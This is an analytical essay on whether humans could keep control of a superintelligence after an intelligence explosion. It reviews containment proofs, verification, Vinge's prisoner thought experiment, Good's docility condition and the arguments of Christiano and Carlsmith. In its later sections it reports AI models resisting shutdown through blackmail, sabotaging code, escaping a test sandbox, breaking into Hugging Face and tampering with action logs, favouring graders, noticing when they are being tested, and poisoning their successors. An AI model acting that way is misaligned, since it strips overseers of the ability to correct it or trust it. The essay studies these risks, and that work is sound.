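The comparison with a black hole makes the future after a technological singularity seem harder to predict than it is. *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, published by ArtsJournal, describes Vinge's comparison as one with "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". But the edge is the event horizon, where physicists' equations still work, unlike at the singularity in the centre. An observer who can't see past the horizon can still measure the black hole's mass and calculate what happens to an object that falls in. Similarly, people can still know a good deal about a future they can't see. Vinge himself speculated about software after the singularity in the 2005 slides, though he compared this to a tadpole speculating on wetlands management.

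A superintelligence would still need energy and materials, and even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict chaotic systems indefinitely. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. For some kinds of question, no program can give the right answer in every case. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, consider a system that guesses answers and checks them. They prove that better guesses help it find answers sooner but cannot let it decide every case of such a question.

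These limits justify some firm predictions about what a superintelligence could not do, but they still allow serious harm. Conservation of energy, for example, does not prevent wars. A machine also doesn't have to be perfect to be dangerous. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions in which Stockfish mistakes a draw for a win because it has more pieces, even though it can beat any human player.

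### The argument from the halting problem

Computer science supplies a more formal argument against control. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, argue that no program can decide whether an arbitrary superintelligent program will harm people. They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can take every possible program, together with its input, and always say correctly whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. The new proof shows that a perfect test for harm would solve this problem too:

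1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly says whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I, and ask whether T ever stops.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
4. If T stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If T runs for ever, the new program never reaches the harmful part.
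5. Give the new program to the harm checker. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
6. The harm checker can therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Since that is impossible, there is no perfect harm checker.

The proof is correct, but the paper's title overstates the result. The paper calls a machine containable only if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. A strategy that always blocked the machine would fail this test, even though it would let no harmful action through. The theorem rules out a strategy that never allows a harmful action and never blocks a harmless one.

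The paper also assumes that a superintelligence could run any program on any input. An ordinary laptop can do that too, within the limits of its memory, and the proof makes no use of intelligence. If the proof showed that people can't control a superintelligence, it would show the same about word processors. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use billions of unproved programs with good practical confidence, but doubt that people should have the same confidence in a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a machine might be able to do, and the theorem gives it no further support.

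### Verifying particular programs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reply that the theorem only rules out a method that can determine whether any arbitrary program is safe. People can still choose to build a program whose safety they know how to prove.

Alfonseca and colleagues show how hard prediction can be using busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The best one then known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether about 40 other programs of that size would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem is still unsolvable.

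Kang and Kim explain how a finite proof can cover infinitely many situations. It uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that no single step can destroy, and that rules out the accident. Suppose a crane must never lift its arm above ten metres. The arm starts at two metres, and before each movement the control program calculates where the arm would end up and skips the movement if that is above ten metres. Since the arm starts below the limit and no step takes it above, it never exceeds the limit. The proof would still hold if a second program that nobody understands chose the movements.

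Any such method will miss some safe programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe will stay closed forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when he wrote. But a gatekeeper needs only a list it can check that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse, not a verdict on every program. A tool called eBPF already works this way when it screens additions to the core of an operating system. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

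Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply and argue that a restricted program would be useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change, which require a general-purpose machine that takes in the state of the world. They seem to dismiss the reply too quickly, since the proof for the crane restricts what the arm does without limiting the reasoning behind it. But the crane is an easy case because "above ten metres" has an exact meaning, unlike "harms people". Melo and colleagues face the same difficulty. They propose a judging program that checks each output of an AI system and replaces any bad one with a harmless substitute, but they concede that the hard part is writing the judge. They also require the system to stop after a fixed number of steps, because running a model in a loop can create a program that never finishes, even if the model always finishes each answer.

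A proof of safety also depends on assumptions that it doesn't prove. Kang and Kim list four: the proof checker works correctly, the mathematical theory is consistent, the definition of safety captures what people mean by it, and the system in use matches the one in the proof. The first can fail in practice. In 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several flaws, some of them found by AI systems, that could have let false proofs through.

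The rarity of hard cases is not much comfort either. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a test that observed each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. He then wrote programs that run a checker on themselves and do the opposite of what it predicts. These fooled every checker that tried to save time by not running the program for the full period being checked. A superintelligence trying to get past a checker would be more like these programs than the random ones.

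He also proves that a checker which always gives the right verdict needs roughly as much memory as the largest programs it judges. This comes closest to a mathematical version of the claim that predicting a mind requires being as smart as it is. The result applies only to checkers that must always answer and never be wrong. A smaller checker can stay safe by refusing whatever it can't verify, though it will also refuse some useful programs.

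It is not yet known how much safety people can prove for the AI systems they actually want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) says people are unlikely to restrict themselves to systems simple enough for absolute proof. It recommends checks over a limited period, probabilistic guarantees, and several layers of detection and response. Vinge likewise guessed in his 2005 slides that proof would remain limited to "extremely-constrained applications".

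### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collects arguments from several fields and concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He thinks the best they can hope for is "safer AI", and that this is not enough when human survival is at stake.

Yampolskiy's case rests partly on the burden of proof. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they invest heavily in it, and he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem is. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's answer that people use "impossible" to mean either a mathematical proof from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that". Proving safe AI impossible in the first sense would require ruling out every possible design, since a single counterexample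 would refute the claim. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will solve it in time.

Yampolskiy also chooses to study the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that if people can control that, they can control anything easier. But if they can't, they might still be able to control easier systems, and he accepts that a program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable. He responds that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the worst case. That is a claim about whether people can control technological development, since they will face the worst case only if somebody builds the machine.

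His standard of complete safety is very demanding, but small risks of an irreversible disaster add up. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to about half after 69 years. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total stays below 2 per cent for ever. People could therefore accept a system that is never perfectly safe, provided that they keep making it safer quickly enough. It is unclear whether they could do that while its abilities were also growing.

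"Not fully controlled" also means much less than an irreversible loss of control. For example, parents don't fully control a toddler, but they can still pick him up.

### Control without checking each step

Unpredictability rules out one familiar kind of control, in which an operator understands and approves every action. With a much smarter system, she is like the eleventh-century householder with the sketch of an air conditioner, and can't understand the plan well enough to check it. She can refuse it, which keeps her safe but gives up the benefit, or she can trust the system.

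She may still have guarantees about outcomes. One kind depends on the system's goals, as with the friend who drives to the airport, so it is only as reliable as her knowledge of those goals. The other depends on a barrier that holds whatever the goals are, as with the crane, and can fail if she overlooks a way around it. Yudkowsky warns that this is an easy mistake to make. A machine that plays noughts and crosses seems to have at most nine possible moves, but if it could use its own circuits as a radio transmitter, it could reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

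Self-improvement makes both kinds of guarantee harder to keep. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who approves the design of a smarter successor must do so without knowing exactly what the successor will do. This applies to AI systems designing their successors as well as to people. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski therefore studies which properties of an agent persist when it can change itself. A system that starts out safe must also have no motive to remove its safeguards or manipulate people into removing them.

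## How rapid self-improvement could lead to loss of control

Even if an intelligence explosion made AI systems far more capable than any person, people might still be able to correct them and switch them off. I. J. Good thought this was possible if the first such machine was docile, and a docile machine might build docile successors. An argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to a loss of control therefore also needs premises about what the systems would try to do and why nobody could stop them.

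### The Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In Thorstad's reconstruction, it goes roughly like this:

1. Self-improving AI becomes superintelligent very quickly, perhaps within days and at most within years.
2. Because this happens so fast, one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate the world. Its system can then form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.
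3. A mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Almost any final goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and to gain resources and power (the instrumental convergence thesis).
5. The system's goals may therefore conflict with people's, and unless people have taken effective precautions, the system gets its way.

Chess illustrates the orthogonality thesis. A programmer can turn a program that is superb at winning into one that is superb at losing by reversing how it scores positions. The program still searches just as deeply, but now it looks for losing moves. Thorstad mentions the objection that greater intelligence might bring better moral reasoning. This would help only if the system also wanted to act on its conclusions, and plenty of people understand an ethical argument and then ignore it. But the thesis is only about what is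 possible. A superintelligence could have terrible goals or excellent ones, so we can't rely on intelligence to ensure good goals, but the thesis alone doesn't show that there is any danger.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with different goals would have reasons to seek some of the same things. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess can both achieve more with extra computers, and neither can achieve anything once somebody switches it off. But a system might not act on these reasons. Most people would find a million pounds useful but never rob a bank, because they care about other things and would probably get caught. A system might likewise have goals that include accepting correction. The risk of getting caught is a less dependable restraint, since it shrinks as the system becomes more capable.

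An intelligence explosion supports some of these premises much better than others:

| Premise | What an explosion contributes |
|---|---|
| AI quickly becomes superintelligent | This is the explosion itself |
| One project gains a decisive advantage | Support, because very fast growth can widen a lead |
| Almost any intelligence can go with almost any goal | Nothing |
| Almost any goal gives reasons to seek power | Nothing, though a more capable system is likelier to succeed |
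| The system's actual goals conflict with people's | Nothing directly, though haste makes mistakes likelier |

Thorstad rightly concludes that casting doubt on the intelligence explosion is a promising way to resist the argument. If superintelligence emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, so the claim that a singleton would emerge needs a separate defence. The last row of the table matters at least as much, because someone who accepts the explosion can still deny that the system would have the wrong goals.

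### The warning of September 2026

The argument dates from a time when no AI system could do much AI research, but some of the people who run AI research now make a newer version of it. On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that automation might soon compress years of AI progress into months or less. The 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They also include the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*).

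The paper says only that self-improving models could create an explosion, although Olson writes that, according to the group, they "will create" one. The paper's central calculation assumes that AI already does all the research. It averages estimates from three fields of AI to get a λ (the benefit of extra researchers) of 1.40 and a β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

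The value of λ is surprising because it means that twice as many researchers would work more than twice as fast, whereas Jones's model assumes that researchers get in each other's way and caps λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That small difference matters less than the uncertainty about the ratio, because in two of the three fields the plausible range extends well below 1, where progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation also leaves out any shortage of computing power or data.

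Their claim about control is just as conditional. They argue that an intelligence explosion could leave society too little time to respond, weaken human oversight of AI research and erode the checks that powerful institutions place on one another. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, describes the worst case as systems that "irreversibly escape human control". That would be a loss of control in the strict sense, but it depends on several steps, each of which could fail.

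### Safety work falls behind

If AI sped up everything equally, the order of events would stay the same. Suppose safety researchers need five years to solve a problem that will become dangerous in six. If AI made all research ten times faster, the solution would arrive after six months and the danger after about seven. But if safety research became only five times faster while other research became ten times faster, the solution would take a year, and people would face the danger without it for about five months.

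Ord thinks that self-improving AI would probably speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction, with AI capabilities advancing faster than technical safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to understand what was happening. The preprint *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* likewise argues that automation will help capabilities research much more than alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. One likely reason is that researchers can often measure within hours whether a change makes a model faster or more accurate, but they have no equally good test of whether the model is aligned.

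Some defences also depend on physical work. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus then copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person at a time. Defenders might keep up in computer security, where attack and defence are both mostly digital.

The research itself would also become harder to oversee. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce) a day. Chan and colleagues estimate how many tokens a day of expert research would use, and conclude that the company could run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million top researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Even at the lowest figure, if the company's 4,000 human researchers did nothing but supervise, each would have to follow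 500 AI researchers and would have about one minute a day for each.

According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. As people do less of the work, they may lose the expertise they need to notice mistakes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that as systems become more capable, "the results become harder to interpret". In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) quotes him and argues that automation necessarily means less and less human oversight, because there isn't enough human attention to oversee all the work.

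Overseers have limited attention, but they don't have to read everything, just as tax inspectors don't examine every receipt. If one piece of work in a hundred contains a fault, a random sample of 300 pieces has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty piece, whether the AI researchers produced ten thousand pieces or ten million. Sampling works much less well if somebody has hidden the fault in a single important place, and it fails completely if the inspector wouldn't recognise the fault.

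AI could help with both difficulties. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. They also say that reliably using AI to oversee other AI is still an unsolved problem. Safety work therefore need not fall behind, but keeping pace would take deliberate effort, and companies have stronger commercial reasons to speed up work on AI capabilities.

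### Flaws pass from one generation to the next

In a self-improvement loop, a flawed AI system may pass its flaw on to the successor it helps build. This could happen by accident, for instance if the system writes training examples that reflect its own faulty behavior. Ord warns that a single system with the wrong goals might also deliberately corrupt all the systems after it, which Chan and colleagues call "poisoning" the successors.

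Whether flaws build up depends on how many the developers remove. Suppose that each new generation has a 5 per cent chance of picking up a serious flaw. If nobody removes any flaws, the chance that the tenth generation is flawed is about 40 per cent, and it keeps rising towards 100 per cent in later generations. But if checks before each handover remove half of all flaws, the chance levels off at just under 10 per cent. The checks might become less effective if a flawed system tried to hide its flaws. If they removed only a tenth of the flaws, the chance would level off at about a third.

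Faster self-improvement shortens the time between generations but doesn't by itself change any of these percentages. A chain that would have taken ten years might take one, leaving less time for each check. The objection to this mechanism is that inheritance is no more certain than any other outcome of training. Developers can train a successor on different data, have an unrelated model inspect it, or go back to an earlier generation. Going back works only if they discover a problem before they depend too heavily on the newer systems.

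Current models give some reason for worry. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe case studies in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled material. Developers use code and labels to build new models. However, these were separate failures, and a system that occasionally does bad work is very different from one that steers its successors towards a goal of its own.

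### Fewer small failures to learn from

People often make a technology safe by studying its minor accidents. In 2026, OpenAI gave hacking tests to about 1,200 of its AI agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access they were not supposed to have, broke into the AI company Hugging Face for private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation in August. This is how learning from a mild failure should work, because although the agents did real harm, people could stop them, study them and prepare for the next generation.

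If progress were ten times as fast, the month between the disclosure and the investigation would have brought most of a year's worth of new capabilities at today's pace. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic would have described models that were the equivalent of two years out of date. A company that released a model every four months would put more than three years of today's progress into each one. Ord fears that society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do, because hardly any of them would be around for long.

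The size of the steps is partly a matter of choice. A company can test a model at many points during training, release versions more often, or wait. Christiano's argument that a slightly worse system usually comes before an extremely powerful one applies here too. There should therefore be intermediate systems even in a fast takeoff, but there would not be time to study them.

Mild failures also help only if people respond to them. Piper observes that the companies plan to hand over more of their research to AI, even though one might have expected the Hugging Face incident to lead to closer supervision of the next models. Slower progress would give the companies more chances to learn from such failures, but it wouldn't ensure that they did.

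### A lead becomes decisive

Suppose that AI capability doubles every year and that the leading company is three months ahead of its rival, so its systems are about 1.2 times as capable. The leader then automates its research and progresses ten times as fast. By the time its rival does the same three months later, the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress, and its systems are nearly six times as capable as its rival's. From then on, both companies progress at the same speed, so the ratio stays the same.

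In an explosion with a finite-time singularity, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's keeps rising. Suppose the growth exponent is 2, and the leader is on course to reach its singularity in 24 months and the rival in 27. At first, the leader's systems are about 1.1 times as capable as the rival's. They are twice as capable when the leader is three months from its singularity, four times as capable at one month, and 31 times as capable at three days. The leader stays three months ahead throughout. This is the best reason to think that an explosion would give one project a decisive advantage, and it depends on growth being explosive.

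In a real race, rivals can copy ideas, hire away staff or steal the model. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by only about four months, though that is a long time if the leader is moving ten times as fast. Better AI also doesn't immediately produce better weapons or factories, because experiments, supply chains and construction take time. And a lead gives control only if the leader uses it that way. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after the Second World War, and it did not use them to take over the world.

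A rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind might act before that happened. Chan and colleagues think even the prospect of a decisive military lead could provoke threats or a preemptive attack. So an intelligence explosion might lead to a war between states instead of domination by one of them.

Even a decisive lead would at first belong to a company or a government. If the AI systems obeyed their owner, a small group of people might gain power over everyone else. Chan and colleagues point out that rulers normally need the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, and that automating the functions of the state would reduce that need. This would drastically, and perhaps permanently, change who makes decisions, but some people would still control the AI. The AI itself would gain the advantage only if it also stopped obeying its owners, which depends on its goals.

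### The danger of speed alone

The examples about safety research, small failures and successive generations assumed only a constant tenfold speed-up. Ord makes the general point in the conclusion of his paper. If people alone would reach the level A(t) after a time t, AI that makes research ten times as fast would reach A(10t). The curve is compressed but keeps its shape, so an exponential curve stays exponential. Yet each year would bring a decade of progress, which Ord thinks would introduce many of the same dangers.

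AI research could become too fast for people to manage even without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's objections to sustained, accelerating growth may all be correct, and Ord argues that a finite-time singularity is harder to reach than many models suggest, but neither conclusion shows that the pace will be manageable. If research sped up tenfold and then held steady, an agency that took two years to write a safety rule would face twenty years' worth of progress at the earlier pace by the time it finished.

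Explosive growth makes control harder to keep than a one-time speedup does. A government that knows progress will be ten times as fast can prepare by drafting rules early or delegating emergency powers. If the pace keeps rising, every such plan eventually becomes too slow. A lead that keeps widening also requires faster-than-exponential growth, as the race between the two companies shows.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a century of technological progress could take place within a few years. Leaders would have to make many decisions in rapid succession that are hard to reverse, such as those about new weapons or the rights of digital minds. They might well make bad decisions under such pressure, but people would lose control only if they gave up the ability to make later decisions or had it taken from them.

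### Vinge's prisoner and Vinge's rabbits

One way to keep that ability is to confine the machine. Before Vinge wrote his essay, the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and having people examine their results and use only what was safe. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical" and supported this with a thought experiment.

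Vinge described a person confined to a house, with only limited contact with masters outside who think a million times more slowly. One year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, within some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could think up "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

A machine that sends nothing out is safe but useless. People can benefit from it only by acting on something it produces, and cleverer advice is both more valuable and harder to check.

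Vinge's analogy of a fast-thinking prisoner is less convincing as a proof that confinement must fail. Extra time to think helps only a mind that can use it. Vinge himself asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years, and plainly thought not. He meant this to show that a truly superhuman mind would be more than a fast one, but it also shows that speed alone can't solve every problem. The prisoner also needs information that thinking can't supply, and he can't hurry his masters. They can take a month over each piece of advice, or ask only questions whose answers they know how to check. These precautions cause delay, and a competitor with fewer scruples might not wait. Vinge made the same point about rules built into a machine's mind, so his case depends as much on competition between people as on the machines' intelligence.

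Recent events support Vinge's view of confinement better than his own argument does. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to stay inside a test environment, but they got out without being a million times faster than humans or superhuman in every field. Their escape is evidence that developers sometimes build poor barriers, but it doesn't show that good ones are impossible, and it did not involve an intelligence explosion.

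The thought experiment also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. Readers who imagine themselves locked in a house assume this without noticing. Whether a machine would want to leave depends on its goals, which its speed and intelligence do not determine.

Vinge's comparison of people with rabbits, which cannot use people as tools, has a similar gap. The comparison is apt in that rabbits cannot correct people, and even a well-treated pet rabbit has no say in whether the family moves house. But rabbits did not design people, so they could not choose what people would want, test early versions, or discard the ones that ignored them. AI developers can do all of these things. The comparison shows how helpless people might be if developers wasted these opportunities, but it leaves open whether they will.

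### Good's condition as the missing premise

The argument must assume that Good's condition fails, meaning that the first ultraintelligent machine is not docile. If it is docile, an explosion need not end human control. Each system could design a more capable successor that accepts correction just as readily, and could help people check that the successor does. An intelligence explosion of well-aligned systems may be unlikely, but it is not contradictory.

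Like Good, Vinge could imagine an obedient superintelligent machine, which he described as "a willing slave, who has 1000 times your capabilities in every way". He called the idea a wonderful dream and pictured a universe full of benevolent gods, but again objected that competition would favour more dangerous machines. He and Good therefore agreed that such a machine could exist but disagreed about what people would build.

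To be docile in the sense Good's condition requires, a system must accept correction as well as treat people kindly. A system that took good care of people but refused ever to be switched off would have taken control from them, even if they were happy. The condition also has to hold for later systems. The first system must accept correction and pass this on to the systems it builds, and people must be able to tell a system that accepts correction from one that is waiting for a better moment to refuse. Developers now shape AI systems mainly by training them, so whether these requirements are met depends largely on what training produces. Several experiments from 2026 offer evidence on this.

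The most encouraging results come from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct a fault found in tests the year before. In fictional scenarios, AI models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competing system. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1 per cent.

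A different set of examples worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, the AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the test had mostly improved performance on that test. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

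The difference is crucial in an intelligence explosion because each new generation would be more capable than the last and would face situations that nobody had trained it for. Good behaviour learned only for familiar cases would soon fail, while an understanding of why the behaviour is good might carry over. The tests used fictional scenarios and old models, so the results show that some training generalises, but not that it would still generalise in systems far above human ability.

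The experiments also showed one model's judgement improving another's conduct, through the same channel that could pass on a flaw. Claude wrote the dilemmas and the advice, then revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that final revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. People contributed too, since the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write the examples instead of Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to misbehave.

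Less encouraging results came in July. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied how a model changes during reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores its work. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference it followed. The later versions followed the grader more.

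A model that optimises for its grader's approval will behave well whenever it predicts that the grader is watching and prefers good behaviour. It will therefore pass many safety tests, but those passes will tell people little about what it would do when it predicts otherwise. In a self-improvement loop, the grader may itself be an AI system. The experiment deliberately left out safety training, so it reveals a pressure that such training has to overcome, but not how often the training succeeds.

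Safety training can also work only in situations similar to those it covered. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused harm.

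So Good's condition has not been met, though it may still be. Developers can make models behave much better, and they are beginning to understand which methods work and why, but they cannot yet count on good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. An intelligence explosion would make those situations more common and leave less time to investigate them. Kutasov and colleagues published their explanation of the blackmail the year after the original experiments. If research had been moving ten times as fast, Anthropic would by then have been training models about a decade more advanced, and someone would have had to check whether the explanation still applied to them.

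## Loss of control without an intelligence explosion

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman traces that warning back to Vinge and replies that AI systems are nowhere near sustaining their own improvement. If he is right, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument loses its first premise, the rapid arrival of superintelligence. But several later arguments for a loss of control don't use that premise and would hold even if people kept making all the improvements themselves.

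The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, defines loss of control by how hard it would be to regain control. The definition doesn't depend on how fast the systems improved or who designed them, so it doesn't assume an intelligence explosion. The 2025 edition distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine people's control, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop overseeing them properly. The 2026 edition, published in February, judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities that a loss of control would require, and reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

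### Measurable targets and influence-seeking systems

A year after defining slow and fast takeoff, Paul Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* (2019) that failure would probably be slower than in the usual picture, where a powerful system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He described this slower failure in two parts.

The slow loss of control comes from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people care about. Trial and error works well for persuading people to vote for a candidate, because a campaign can count the votes, but badly for helping them work out whether they should. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goals.

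Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first the system sends patrols to the right streets, and both reported and actual crime fall. Later, the easiest way to improve the figure is to make crimes harder to report. The city notices and switches to a survey of how safe residents feel, and the system learns to make them feel safe. Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while. Eventually, he thought, the systems would become too complicated for people to repair, and the job would fall to other AI systems that also pursued measurable targets. He doubted that everyone would ever agree that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a time.

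Companies and bureaucracies already pursue bad targets, which makes this story believable but also less alarming. Societies have survived many misleading statistics, partly because people inside the institutions could see the problem and object. Christiano claims that this check stops working once human reasoning can no longer compete with what trial and error produces. Whether that happens depends much more on how capable AI becomes and how much people rely on it than on how fast it advances.

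The other part is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence for its own sake would score well because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for worry is that influence is useful for many different goals. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to scheme.

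Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as people could replace them. The danger comes when society relies on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. In a war or a serious cyberattack, a few systems fail and push others into conditions they never met in training, so those fail as well. The influence-seekers then no longer have a reason to cooperate. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

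So a slow process can still end with humans losing control in a day, without a jump in AI capability or a change in its growth law. Christiano called fast takeoff a key risk factor because it would make all these problems worse. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected the same basic failures to happen inside one AI company instead of across the world.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made his argument precise enough to give each premise a probability, assuming the premises before it are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

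| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% |
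| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

None of Carlsmith's premises is about how fast AI improves. He wrote that he was less focused than others on recursive self-improvement or on a single actor dominating the world, and he did not regard a sudden or concentrated takeoff as essential. His argument relies instead on the AI opposing human control. Unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, a capable system with the wrong goals would try to stop people from correcting it, and would keep trying after the first attempt failed.

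He stressed that the numbers are guesses, but they show which disagreements matter. By December 2026 companies are selling AI agents that plan and act, and the incentives to deploy them are clear. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain, and changes nothing else, gets about 10 per cent. Keeping the original figures but setting the chance that the loss of power would spread to all of humanity at one in ten gives little more than 1 per cent.

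*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's case and lists as a precondition that some systems know whether they are in training or in use. Evidence for this precondition has also emerged. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that AI systems can notice when somebody is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A system with that ability can look safer than it is, which makes people more likely to deploy a flawed one.

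### Institutions that stop depending on people

Christiano and Carlsmith assume that some AI systems have the wrong goals. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even without a coordinated attempt by AI to seize power, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the reasons why large institutions serve people. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions need people to function, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an institution that didn't. Even the cruellest governments of the past needed workers and soldiers, which limited how badly they could treat their populations as a whole.

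A customer can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers earn a living by producing it, and her own work earns her the money to pay for it. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI may be able to do both kinds of work. Investors would then prefer firms that don't keep people in charge of every decision, because those firms would be faster and cheaper to run.

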